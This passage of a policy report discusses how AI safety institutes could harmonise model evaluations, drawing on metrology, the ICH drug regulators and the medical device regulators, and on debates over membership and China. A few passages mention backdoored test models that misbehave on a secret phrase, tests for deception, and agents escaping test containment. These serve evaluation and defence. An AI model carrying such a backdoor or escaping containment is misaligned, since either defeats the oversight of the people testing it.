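NPL can base its measurements of resistance on the quantum Hall effect, a physical phenomenon that produces a known resistance of about 12,900 ohms. A model's ability to break into computers has no comparable natural reference. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI evaluation has little metrology and no general theory of measurement. The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) found that current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision.

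Two AI institutes could compare their results even without a reference value. The CIPM's arrangement allows specialists to compare laboratories in pairs this way in exceptional cases. The institutes would learn whether their results agree, but not whether the test measures the danger they care about.

The object being measured may also change between measurements. The resistors that metrologists circulate drift slightly in transit. A much worse problem for AI testing is that a developer can alter a model behind its online interface without telling the testers. An open-weight model is more stable than a resistor, since every institute can hold an identical copy of the file, but the results still depend on the computers that run it. Messing cites research in which the computing set-up alone made accuracy vary with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points, even at a temperature of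 zero.

Unlike measuring a resistor, testing a model can also affect later results, because the questions can leak into its training data. Institutes could keep a large secret bank of questions and draw a fresh sample for each comparison. If each institute drew its own sample, fewer people would see each question, but the comparison would be less precise than if they all used the same questions. For important comparisons, sharing a sample once and then retiring it seems a reasonable compromise, though replacing good questions is expensive.

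The most awkward difference between metrology and AI testing is how skill affects the results. An electrical laboratory's errors can fall on either side of the true value, and a more skilled laboratory gets closer to it. A more skilled AI tester usually finds more ability in the model, so poor testing lowers the score. The average of ten institutes' scores would therefore understate what the model can do. For a dangerous capability, the highest score that other institutes can reproduce would be a more useful reference than the average.

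This would change what a disagreement means. If one institute gets a score of 62 per cent for a model and another gets 71, and the second can show the first how it got the extra nine points, both learn something about the model as well as about each other. Institutes testing ordinary use would have no reason to prefer the higher score.

### What the institutes could borrow

The institutes could use metrology's blind comparisons almost unchanged, with each institute submitting its score before seeing the others'. They would also have to state an uncertainty with each score and let a coordinator publish all the results, including the bad ones.

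The institutes could also adopt the rule on unresolved deviations. An institute whose results kept differing from the others' would have to state a larger uncertainty or stop offering that kind of test until it found the cause. None of this requires an agreed danger threshold, but governments would have to accept public evidence that their own institute was less accurate than another country's.

Peer assessment may be the most useful practice to borrow, because it can find faults that test scores do not show. Visitors from other institutes could watch a test, read a sample of transcripts and check how the host controls access to models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), even that institute, the best-funded of them, planned an independent review after its accident with AI agents in July 2026. The review was to be with METR, an American non-profit that also tests AI models. Wählisch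 argues that an institute's own security practices should face the same scrutiny that the institute applies to companies.

Developers might object to foreign visitors seeing the results of confidential tests. An institute could show its procedures on an open-weight model instead, although the visitors would then learn less about how it handles secrets. The Frontier Model Forum also warns in a report on third-party assessments that outsiders may be unable to replicate a developer's tests exactly. They may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts, and technical systems that a company cannot securely share.

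Mutual recognition between AI safety institutes should start with narrow claims. Metrology institutes accept one another's certificates only for listed quantities and ranges, so recognition of a laboratory's temperature measurements does not extend to its measurements of mass. AI institutes could, for example, recognise one another's results on a specified type of automated cybersecurity test long before they recognised general judgements that a model was safe.

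### Proposals to accredit AI evaluators

Businesses and governments also buy tests from private evaluators, and they have few ways to tell good evaluators from bad ones. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results difficult to compare. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems, found that fewer than 5 per cent of the studies referred to an established standard or certification, and that more than half did not specify the auditor's role. Most of the audits had been proposed but not carried out.

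*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an accreditation programme with several tiers. The lowest would cover basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could add endorsements in particular specialties. Governments that buy audits could require the whole auditing organisation to be accredited. The paper also proposes an oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. A significant share of its board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. The paper recommends making the system acceptable in several jurisdictions to reduce the risk that one government controls it.

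The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal body for the United States. Garcia and Siegel Singh object that AI safety claims still rest on tests by developers or by assessors the developers have chosen. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee them and assign them to companies. It would collect fees from developers that opted in.

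That last power matters because an accredited laboratory may be competent and still depend on the goodwill of the customer who pays it. Neutral assignment would weaken this dependence, much as an expert witness depends less on a litigant when the court picks the witness. But if the fee is voluntary, the companies most worried about an unfriendly auditor can easily opt out, so the scheme would probably need a law or a strong commercial incentive to support it.

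An American clearinghouse could also leave other countries still having to decide whether to accept its auditors' reports. Using the existing accreditation system would help, since its recognition arrangement is already in place. The Asia-Pacific group of accreditation bodies already lists AI management systems in an overview of its own arrangement (APAC, 2026). A certificate for an AI management system shows that a company has organised its AI work in an approved way, but not that anybody has tested a model competently.

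Accrediting AI testers would require methods that assessors could check. ISO/IEC 17025 does not have to contain an AI test, because a laboratory seeks accreditation for specific methods and shows that they work. An evaluator could probably do this soon for automated tests with clear answers. But specialists do not yet agree on a valid way to test whether a model deceives its users, and accrediting a weak test could make it look more reliable than it is.

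The Network's members could help by running proficiency tests, in which an organiser gives several laboratories the same task and compares their results. An institute could send evaluators a set of transcripts that a panel of experts had already marked, or a small model trained to misbehave when it receives a secret phrase. In both cases the organiser would know the right answer, which is unusual for AI. Accreditation bodies could use the results when assessing private evaluators, and the institutes would take the tests too.

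## How drug and medical device regulators harmonised without a treaty

Drug regulators have gone further than metrology institutes, which can accept one another's measurements without committing any regulator to act on them. Since 1990 a growing number of drug regulators have agreed, without a treaty, on what evidence a company should submit to get a medicine approved. They did this through the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use (ICH), and each has applied the agreed texts under its own law. Seven of the Network's ten members have a drug regulator in ICH and so already know how to cooperate in this way: Britain, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

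When ICH began in 1990, the European Union, Japan and the United States had different rules for showing how long a medicine keeps its quality in storage, so companies ran several sets of stability studies on the same product. According to ICH's thirtieth-anniversary history (ICH, 2021), stability testing was the most urgent topic at the start.

The regulators and research-based drug companies of the three markets founded ICH in April 1990. They produced nearly 30 guidelines in the first decade, and ICH had 67 by 2021. The guidelines cover the quality of medicines, laboratory and animal safety studies, clinical trials, and subjects that cut across these categories, such as the format of an application.

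### Who decides

Companies had a lot of power in ICH's early years. *Transnational pharmacogovernance*, a study of how countries' drug policies converge, records that industry and regulators had equal votes on standards and that industry representatives could chair working groups. The industry's international federation housed and funded ICH.

Regulators gave themselves the final say in ICH in 2012, and in 2015 they turned it from an informal conference into a non-profit association under Swiss law. *ICH Reform* (Lindström-Gommers, 2016), a presentation by the chair of the ICH Assembly, lists the aims of the change. Regulators wanted to separate their role in decisions from that of the companies they regulate, to bring in more countries, and to depend less on industry money by having all members pay fees. Industry associations kept their seats in the Assembly and can still appoint experts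 to working groups, but they cannot vote on whether to adopt a guideline.

### From proposal to guideline

Any member or observer can propose a topic. A management committee picks the proposals it supports, and the Assembly decides on them each June. A small group then writes a concept paper on the problem to be solved and a business plan, which weighs the costs and benefits of harmonising the subject and asks whether regulators could put the result into practice. After that, the work goes through five steps:

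1. Experts from regulators and industry agree on a technical document.
2. All members, including industry, try to reach consensus on it, and the regulators then adopt it as a draft.
3. Each regulator consults the public in its own country or region, and the experts work through the comments.
4. The regulators adopt the final guideline.
5. Each regulator puts it into effect at home.

The Assembly can vote if consensus fails, but by 2021 it had never needed to vote on whether to start a topic. Each working group is led by a rapporteur, who looks for scientific agreement, and a regulatory chair, who keeps the group to its procedures and timetable. The experts normally meet in person for a week twice a year, and ICH credits some of its agreements to coffee breaks and evening conversations at these meetings.

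The Network's members could copy most of this quickly, since it requires rules and a small secretariat rather than new laws. The business plan would be especially useful because it would make the institutes ask, before drafting a text, who would use it, a question their first best practice document leaves rather open.

### One guideline from draft to use

E6, the guideline on good clinical practice, sets out the duties of researchers, sponsoring companies and ethics boards in trials that test medicines on people. ICH issued the first version in 1996 and recently completed a thorough revision, called E6(R3).

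| Date | Stage of the revision |
|---|---|
| 2018 | ICH paper on renovating the guideline |
| May 2023 | Draft released for public consultation |
| January 2025 | ICH regulators adopt the principles and first annex |
| July 2025 | Both take effect in the European Union |
| September 2025 | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues them as guidance |
| June 2026 | ICH adopts a second annex, on newer trial designs |
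| January 2027 | Second annex due to take effect in the European Union |

The dates of the draft and its adoption come from *ICH adopts E6(R3) guideline on good clinical practices* (Eglovitch, 2025), and the date of US adoption comes from *US FDA's Adoption of ICH E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice* (Sidley Austin, 2025). The revision took at least six years, so ICH is hardly faster than the IAEA. But the last stage, adoption by each regulator, was quick, because regulators who help write a text have little left to dispute when they adopt it. The European Medicines Agency's scientific committee adopted the second annex 22 days after ICH did, according to the agency's page *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*.

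ICH's guidelines have different legal weight in different places. The EU's regulation on clinical trials requires sponsors and researchers to take appropriate account of ICH's guidelines on good clinical practice. FDA guidance is not binding, but a company that ignores it risks having the agency reject its data after an expensive trial. Regulators can get companies to comply under either arrangement because they decide whether a product may be sold, so ICH did not have to make its members' legal systems alike.

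The American example also qualifies the earlier point that Washington prefers private standards. The FDA helped found ICH and still issues guidelines that governments adopted, although companies had a large part in drafting them. American officials can evidently accept this kind of body when American companies gain from it.

### How ICH checks its members

A regulator that wants to join ICH must already have implemented three guidelines: E6, Q1 on stability testing and Q7 on the manufacture of active ingredients. It must also have attended at least three meetings in the previous two years and supplied experts. After joining, it has five years to implement five more guidelines, including the common format for applications, and should adopt the rest as soon as possible.

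ICH distinguishes three levels of compliance: whether a regulator declares that it has implemented a guideline, whether it has done so without adding unjustified requirements, and whether it follows the guideline when reviewing applications. The last is the hardest to check from the regulator's own documents, so ICH hired an outside research centre to survey companies as well as regulators. About 30 companies took part in each round. Eglovitch (2024), in *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation*, reports that adoption had risen since 2019 among observers and newer members, and that companies and regulators largely agreed on how well the regulators were doing. A regulator with a poor result can lose its eligibility for election to the management committee.

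Companies are well placed to grade their regulators, because a company that files the same application in ten countries notices at once when one of them asks for something extra. Companies have also defended uniformity against regulators. When a draft guideline on changes to approved medicines would have let members adopt only parts of it, European drug companies objected strongly, according to Citeline's *EU Pharma Slams ICH Proposal For Selective Adoption Of Quality Guideline*.

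The Network's members have no duty to implement its documents, and no survey checks whether they do. The Network could start by getting its member institutes to follow the best practice document in their own tests, which they can do without a law. Others would have little reason to follow the document if the institutes did not. Developers and private evaluators could report whether the institutes were following it.

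### Medical devices

Device regulators began much as drug regulators did. In 1992 officials and companies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United States formed the Global Harmonization Task Force, in which industry took part on an equal footing. IMDRF's *GHTF Archives* summarises the task force's history.

In October 2011 regulators from the same five jurisdictions, joined by Brazil and China, met in Ottawa with the World Health Organization to set up a replacement for the task force, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). Companies no longer had seats. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Global device task force reforms without industry*, the old task force's vice-chair, who ran an Australian industry association, wrote that the regulators would consult others but wanted their own forum. Gaffney (2012), in *IMDRF Concludes Inaugural Meeting, Looks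 to Assume GHTF Duties*, reports that after the first meeting members were still working out industry's role and how far to rely on the task force's documents.

The new International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) chose modest subjects. Citeline's *With Transition To IMDRF, Focus Shifts To Convergence On Discrete Regulatory Practices* describes working groups on practical measures that members could adopt without changing national legislation. The Network would be wise to do the same, since few of its members can expect their parliaments to pass legislation soon.

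One practical result was the Medical Device Single Audit Program. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States recognise and supervise private auditing organisations. An auditor visits a manufacturer once, instead of the manufacturer having several visits, and checks its quality management against an international standard and the rules of the countries where it sells. Each regulator then uses the report as it sees fit and keeps its right to decide. The FDA, for example, accepts the report in place of a routine inspection.

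Since 2019 Canada has required the audit for all but the lowest-risk devices. Manufacturers that sell there need the audit anyway, and can use the report in the other four countries at little extra cost. An AI version could work the same way. If the European Commission required an outside audit of how a developer controls its most capable models, Britain or Japan could accept the report without passing a law of its own. The report would cover only the company's procedures, as a certificate for an AI management system does, so the model would also have to be tested.

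Drug and device regulators both reduced industry's formal power over time. The Network, by contrast, starts with only public bodies as members and must decide how much of a role to give developers. Developers know their models best, but most of the institutes already depend on them for access. ICH's current arrangement, in which companies help write the text but only governments vote on it, seems a sensible compromise. The members should settle the voting rules and the funding before any company joins, since regulators in ICH took 22 years to get the final say.

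### Control over the market

Each of ICH's three founding regulators could keep a medicine out of a large market. When they agreed on a stability test, companies ran it because they could not sell their medicines without it. Most of the Network's institutes have no power to keep a product off the market.

The most serious difference from ICH is that most of the Network's members are not regulators, but they would not all have to become regulators for a common AI test to carry force. ICH started with three markets, and its guidelines later spread to countries that wanted the same medicines. The European Commission alone could give a common AI test much of its force. The other institutes would still have to persuade their ministries to use the test, and the Network might have to invite regulators to its meetings alongside the testers.

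### One file for several countries

Companies contributed staff and money to harmonisation because it saved them work. In 2000 ICH completed the Common Technical Document, a single structure for an application to sell a medicine. A company can use this structure, together with common rules on the tests, to compile one set of data and submit it to many authorities. Before ICH, differing national requirements could also lead to more animal studies. Regulators agreed, for instance, to shorten long-term toxicity studies in non-rodents from twelve months to nine.

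ICH standardised the evidence and left each country to decide whether to approve a medicine. Two regulators can read the same file and disagree about whether a medicine's benefits justify its risks. This is encouraging for the Network, whose members have not agreed on how much risk is acceptable. They could still agree on what a developer's file should contain, and governments that tolerate different levels of risk could use the same file.

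AI developers do not yet have the drug companies' reason to want common tests. They can release a model in most countries without any government test. The tests they do undergo are mostly voluntary, and the British and American institutes have tried not to repeat each other's work, so a common test would save companies very little for now.

### Could new laws create the demand?

European enforcement is the most likely source of demand for harmonisation, but one strict regulator does not force developers to duplicate tests. A developer can design its tests to meet the Commission's requirements and give other governments the same results. The developer has a reason to ask for harmonisation when a second government wants a different test of the same danger.

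South Korea could be that second government, but its fines are too small to put much pressure on developers. The regulator that British MPs proposed in November would matter more, because it could keep a model off the market. If that regulator and the Commission asked for different cybersecurity tests, developers would probably start sending their best engineers to Network meetings.

State laws in the United States could also create demand, but developers would take more of it to Congress. A developer that had to pass differently designed audits in several states would want a single rule, and the simplest way to get one is a federal law that overrides the states. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would do this for audits. Congress cannot change a foreign regulator's rules, so developers need an international agreement to align those. State laws would help the Network mainly if Congress replaced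 them with a federal duty to test, because someone would then have to specify the tests.

For now, the demand is mostly predicted. The Commission's powers are only a few months old, and a committee has only recommended the British regulator. The Network could prepare by asking developers which requests from different governments already overlap, and starting with those.

### Methods that people trusted

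ICH began with subjects its members had long experience with. Chemists knew how to store a tablet in controlled heat and humidity and measure how much of the drug remained. The three regulators disagreed mainly about the storage conditions and the length of the study, and negotiators could settle those differences. AI evaluators, by contrast, often disagree about whether a test measures the right thing.

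The contrast is only partial, because ICH has also dealt with unsettled science. Companies traditionally gave a medicine to rats for two years to test whether it causes cancer. In 2012 ICH began to examine whether evidence from shorter studies and the medicine's known effects could predict the result. Its experts tested the idea on new cases for eight or nine years before releasing a draft allowing companies to skip the two-year rat study for certain medicines.

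The Network can't wait nine years, since the models it tested would be obsolete long before then, but it could still use the design. The Network's best practice document suggests that cheap automated tests can show which models need more expensive study. An institute could record what the cheap test predicts about each new model, run the expensive study anyway, and compare the two. After about a dozen models, the members would have some evidence of whether the cheap test misses dangerous ones. A single institute would need years to collect that many cases, but several institutes could pool theirs.

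Like the IAEA, ICH leaves some of the technical detail to others. Since 2006 it has developed its electronic formats with outside standards organisations so that hospitals and other health bodies can use them too.

ICH still has to update its old guidelines. RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026) reports that ICH published a new version of its stability guideline on 26 November, about nineteen months after the draft. That pace would be too slow for most AI tests.

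### China and the countries that joined later

China belongs to both bodies. It helped set up IMDRF in 2011, and its drug regulator is a member of ICH and has held an elected seat on the management committee since 2018. Hong Kong joined ICH separately on 17 November 2026 as the twentieth regulatory member, with Beijing's support, according to *HK joins int'l drug standards body* (2026), a Hong Kong government announcement. Taiwan's regulator is also a member of ICH, under the name Chinese Taipei. Governments that disagree about sovereignty can evidently still take part in the same technical meetings on medicines.

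China had a place in IMDRF from the first meeting, but when it joined ICH, that body had been writing rules since 1990. Critics of ICH object that a few rich markets and their companies set rules that everyone else has to adopt. There is some evidence for this. In the early period only the European Union, Japan, the United States and their industries had votes, and *Transnational pharmacogovernance* describes the guidelines as reflecting European standards. A new member must implement three guidelines before it can vote on any. In 2021 the founding members, together with Canada and Switzerland, still supplied 58 per cent of the 759 experts in working groups.

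ICH's defenders can reply that it has become much more open since then. Regulators from outside the founding regions have been able to join working groups since 2011. Nigeria and South Africa became members in November 2025, according to *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2025), a report from the Swiss regulator Swissmedic. ICH also pays for some training. Two of the three guidelines that applicants must adopt, E6 and Q1, have just had major revisions, and newer members such as Brazil, China and Singapore could vote on the results. Hong Kong went from observer to member in three years, although its government had expected this to take eight to ten.

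The reply is partly right, but a latecomer can usually change only the details of a system whose structure others chose. Drug regulators could accept this because a country that adopted the guidelines gained access to new medicines and made it easier for its own companies to export. A country that adopted the Network's test methods today would gain much less, because few governments require such tests before a model enters their market. The Network would therefore find it harder than ICH did to write the rules first and invite others afterwards.

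## Who is in the network and who is missing

A country that joins the Network late will have less reason to accept its texts than latecomers to ICH had, so it matters which countries take part while the members are still writing them. The Network has no Latin American members, and Kenya is its only African member. China, whose developers come closest to matching the American ones, is not a member either.

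### How countries got in

The Network seems to have no rule for admitting members. In 2024, Adan and colleagues found no formal procedure for deciding which countries were eligible, and described the Network as a gathering of separate bodies rather than a single body. According to CSIS, it worked by default through consensus or by letting each member opt in. If it still works this way, a single member could probably block a newcomer.

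The network's first members were chosen on diplomatic grounds. Kenya became a member without signing the Seoul statement, while Germany and Italy signed it but are represented only through the European Union. Members also didn't need a working institute, since Kenya had none and Australia had not yet said whether it would create one.

The US Department of Commerce called the ten "initial members" in November 2024, which suggested that others would follow, but no other country seems to have joined. India, the most obvious absence after China, announced an institute in January 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that India built it from existing organisations, as Canada and France did. Germany's institute started only in August 2026. The United Arab Emirates, which Adan and colleagues count among the countries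 with AI development close to the frontier, was not among the ten either.

CSIS recommended opening the Network to more countries but asking each candidate to show minimum expertise and capacity. It feared that a larger group would take longer to agree and that inexperienced members would make working together harder. It also wanted each member's influence to match its contribution. Adan and colleagues proposed tiers of membership instead. Countries with an established institute would be core members, with votes and full access to what the Network shares. Countries just starting work on AI safety would be associates, who could join working groups but not vote. Companies, universities and other governments could be observers.

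Either scheme would probably have given Kenya less say than it has now, which is a drawback for a group that already looks like a rich countries' club. But a published rule would be an improvement, because India or Brazil would know what to build before applying, and the members would have to give a reason for refusing them. World trade rules also favour standards from bodies that are open to all countries.

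### What Kenya can contribute, and what poorer countries need

Kenya's main contribution so far has been its Kiswahili speakers, who helped to show where AI markers were unreliable. The other institutes could not have discovered this without them. But Singapore ran the tests, so Kenya has not yet been able to check a result for itself.

Money is part of the problem. The United States committed $11 million to the Network, including $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency, USAID. The Trump administration had largely dismantled USAID by June 2025, when Singer and colleagues warned of a funding gap. Outside money matters most to countries like Kenya, since richer members can pay for their own staff and computers. Adan and colleagues proposed a joint fund to help members that cannot afford to take part in working groups.

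Yoruba was one of the model's weak languages in the 2024 pilot joint exercise, and no country where it is widely spoken is a member of the Network. Governments outside the Network also have no say in which risks it studies. CSIS argued that developing countries could point out dangers that the current members and their companies had missed. Fraud in local languages might be one of them, and it would be easy to overlook in a programme that prioritised biological weapons and hacking.

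Some poorer governments may want help developing AI more than advice on testing it. When Ethiopia joined a new Chinese-led organisation in July 2026, its technology ministry said membership reflected a commitment to artificial intelligence, digital transformation and international technology cooperation. A network that offers only guidance on evaluation has little to give a government with those priorities. It could be more attractive if it also offered training, shared computing time and test questions in the country's languages.

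The United Nations gives these countries a wider forum. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every government. The panel summarises research but does not prescribe policy, and neither body runs tests. Before the General Assembly acted, Adan and colleagues had suggested that the Network supply speed and technical expertise and the UN supply legitimacy. For example, the Network could send its drafts to the Global Dialogue for comment. Governments outside the Network could then object before its members adopted a text, though they would still have no vote.

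### China's counterpart to the institutes

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight member bodies, including Tsinghua and Peking universities. Unlike the British and American institutes, the association does not test models. Singer and colleagues describe it as a coalition that mainly represents China abroad and also advises the government. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff, budget or research team of its own, and its website was only in English. In a 2026 article for Tsinghua University, Zhao still presented it as a platform for dialogue and cooperation with institutes elsewhere.

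CnAISDA's leaders say that the Chinese government supports the association. Singer and colleagues found the claim credible but could not establish the association's exact relationship with the government. A foreign institute that reached an agreement with CnAISDA would therefore not know whether it had also reached one with the Chinese government.

The name also suggests that a common text could be hard to draft. It puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and China's rules on generative AI have used safety evaluations mainly to keep politically sensitive content out of chatbots' answers. A shared standard for "safety testing" could therefore mean very different things in Beijing and London. A standard for testing whether a model can write malicious code would be much less ambiguous.

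Several Chinese organisations test models or build tests. Adan et al. and Singer et al. describe the most likely partners, all linked to the association.

| Organisation | Relevant work | Complication for foreign partners |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Evaluates models; has worked with Singapore on red teaming | On the US Entity List, which restricts exports to it |
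| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Evaluates models on its Fangsheng platform | Part of the industry ministry |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Built the OpenCompass evaluation platform and a benchmark that covers biological, chemical and cyber weapons | Also supports China's AI industry |
| Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University | Policy research and international conferences | Studies policy and does not specialise in testing |

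Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, also evaluates models. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a second version of the organisation's risk monitoring platform in July 2026. So China has people who could take part in a joint exercise, even though the association has no laboratory.

### Past contacts with the Network

China took part in the summits from which the Network grew. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in Britain, it signed a declaration that supported an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. Chinese representatives also attended the Seoul summit in May 2024, but China did not join the governments that agreed there to create a network of institutes. When the Network met in San Francisco that November, individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings without formal membership.

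Nobody has publicly explained why China was left out. DigiChina records several private theories. The Chinese bureaucracy may have been slow to create an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. The first theory does little to explain China's absence after February 2025, when China had a counterpart. It was never fully convincing, because the Network admitted Kenya, which had no institute.

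Some members have dealt with Chinese organisations on their own. Singapore has worked with the Beijing academy, and UK AISI had approached Chinese organisations by 2025. The Network could use such contacts to learn how Chinese testers work before deciding on any formal role for them.

### China's own international organisation

China has also been building a separate organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It promoted the idea during 2025, although details were still sparse late that year, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony.

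Unlike the Network, WAICO has a formal agreement between states and a headquarters. It also has nearly three times as many members. But Xinhua, China's state news agency, describes only broad aims for it, such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair. WAICO has yet to show that it can test a model or write a technical document, both of which the Network has done.

If WAICO began writing test methods, developers and smaller governments could face two competing sets of methods. China already has domestic texts to start from. In September 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter covered version 3.0 of an AI safety governance framework from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The two sides could avoid rivalry by submitting their methods to ISO and IEC, where Chinese experts also work. Rivalry becomes more likely if each group writes its first standards without seeing the other's drafts.

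### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The Network has kept China out, but the United States, its most powerful member, has been talking to Beijing directly. The two governments launched an AI dialogue in May 2026, according to Concordia AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November. Trump and Xi also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents.

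The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the most detailed account of the plan on 10 November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), he expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is close to the Network's own subject, but its other members, eight countries and the European Union, would not take part.

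Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, they promised more cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. So far, he only expects the two countries to exchange testing practices. At the same gathering, Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

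The rivalry over chips continued throughout. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. China introduced its own AI export controls in October.

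### The arguments for keeping China out

The most serious argument concerns what the institutes would have to share. Singer and colleagues report that American policymakers worry technical cooperation could improve Chinese systems with military uses. This applies directly to capability elicitation, because a rival could use the testers' prompts and tools to get more from its own model. Adan and colleagues list such techniques and details of how a system is built among the things an institute might withhold. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to keep questions about biological weapons private because such questions are dangerous in anybody's hands.

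The argument for keeping China out to protect secrets is strong for test data and results from unreleased models. It is much weaker for general methods, because the Network has already published its advice on bringing out a model's abilities, which anyone in China can read. Even members do not share everything with one another. Adan and colleagues suggested sharing methods for national security tests only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence. The Network could therefore protect secrets without excluding China entirely.

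CSIS makes a more practical case for a small group. It is concerned that expansion would make the Network less nimble. It did not write specifically about China, but the concern applies especially to a geopolitical rival, since American and Chinese drafters might take months to agree on wording that technicians from allied countries could settle quickly. The current members are not especially united, though. The United States and the European Commission agreed on a best practice document even though the United States opposes foreign regulation of its companies and part of the Commission's job is to enforce such regulation.

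American politics may decide whether China takes part, regardless of the arguments. Adan and colleagues want some form of Chinese participation but acknowledge that the United States and its allies might refuse to work with the Chinese government.

### The arguments for letting China in

Adan and colleagues argue that wider membership would make safety standards more consistent across countries, and that China's absence is especially harmful because of its importance in frontier AI. Open-weight models strengthen their argument, because companies all over the world can download a Chinese model such as GLM-5.2. The institutes can test the model without Chinese help, but they need its developer to fix any weaknesses in the next version. The developer is more likely to act on a test that Chinese experts helped to design.

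Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister with close ties to CnAISDA, argued in 2025 that the leading AI powers should find a way to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their other disputes. She also defended open-source models, saying their transparency makes problems easier to find, even if criminals can misuse them more easily. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has warned that openly releasing increasingly powerful models could be catastrophic. A Network that included China would have to write rules that both sides of this debate could use.

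A Chinese report summarised in *AI Safety in China #24* objects that current cross-border evaluations of frontier models involve only a small group of countries. It calls for a UN-centred system with shared evaluation tools and testing platforms. The criticism fairly describes the Network, but the proposed system would be slow and would give most influence over technical questions to governments that have never tested a model.

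Supporters of including China can also cite its membership of the drug and device regulators' networks, and American and Soviet cooperation in the IAEA. The nuclear precedent supports cooperation on preventing accidents more than it supports sharing tests of models' weapons-related capabilities. A safer Soviet reactor gave Moscow no military advantage, but a better method of drawing out a model's hacking skills might give Beijing one.

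Singer and colleagues give a reason to worry less about formal membership. At the Seoul summit, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed. A Chinese industry alliance later wrote its own version of the commitments, which seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Test methods might also spread through local versions if the Network published them clearly enough to copy. But nobody would be responsible for keeping the versions alike, and small differences in a protocol can change a score by several points.

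### Ways of including a country in part

The organisers of the Bletchley summit set a precedent for partial inclusion by inviting Chinese officials to some meetings but not others. Adan and colleagues suggest that the Network could make China an associate member or, if that proved too difficult, accept particular scientists or institutions as observers. An observer from the Shanghai laboratory could comment on a draft without seeing test data or voting. The members would give up little, but China might reject a lower status than members such as Kenya, and observers who cannot influence a text have little reason to promote it at home.

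Temporary working groups might be easier to accept. Adan and colleagues think that groups with a fixed term and a single product would suit Chinese institutions, because a failed project would end on its own. A group would need a subject that both sides see as dangerous and on which neither has much to hide. Loss of control over AI systems is a good candidate. China's AI regulator raised it in September 2026, according to Concordia AI, and American and British officials learned from that summer's incidents that agents can break out of a test. A group could begin with how testers should contain an agent and whom they should warn if it escapes. This work would also give the new alert channel between Washington and Beijing a common definition of a serious incident.

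Regional institutes would help countries that cannot each afford a laboratory. Adan and colleagues mention them as a way to widen membership without duplication, and the EU's AI Office already represents many countries that are not members themselves. An African institute could pool computers and speakers of many languages, and a Latin American one could do the same for Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages. Neither region has a body with the European Commission's power over developers, so a regional institute could run tests and represent its countries jointly, but could not impose tests on developers.

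The Network could do most of this without admitting new members if it published its methods in full and kept only the dangerous test sets secret. For example, it could write a protocol for an automated cybersecurity test and release it with harmless practice tasks. Institutes in China, India and Brazil could then join the members in a blind comparison on an open-weight model. If their results matched the members', the protocol would have passed a harder test than any the Network has tried. The members could keep a second, secret set of tasks for decisions about real models.

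Outsiders would have to trust the members about the secret questions, though less so if the Network let a few outside experts inspect them under supervision. Outsiders would also have no vote on the protocol. The Network could partly make up for this by publishing drafts, inviting comments from any government's institute and answering them in writing, as the IAEA's staff do.

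## How non-binding guidance could gain legal force

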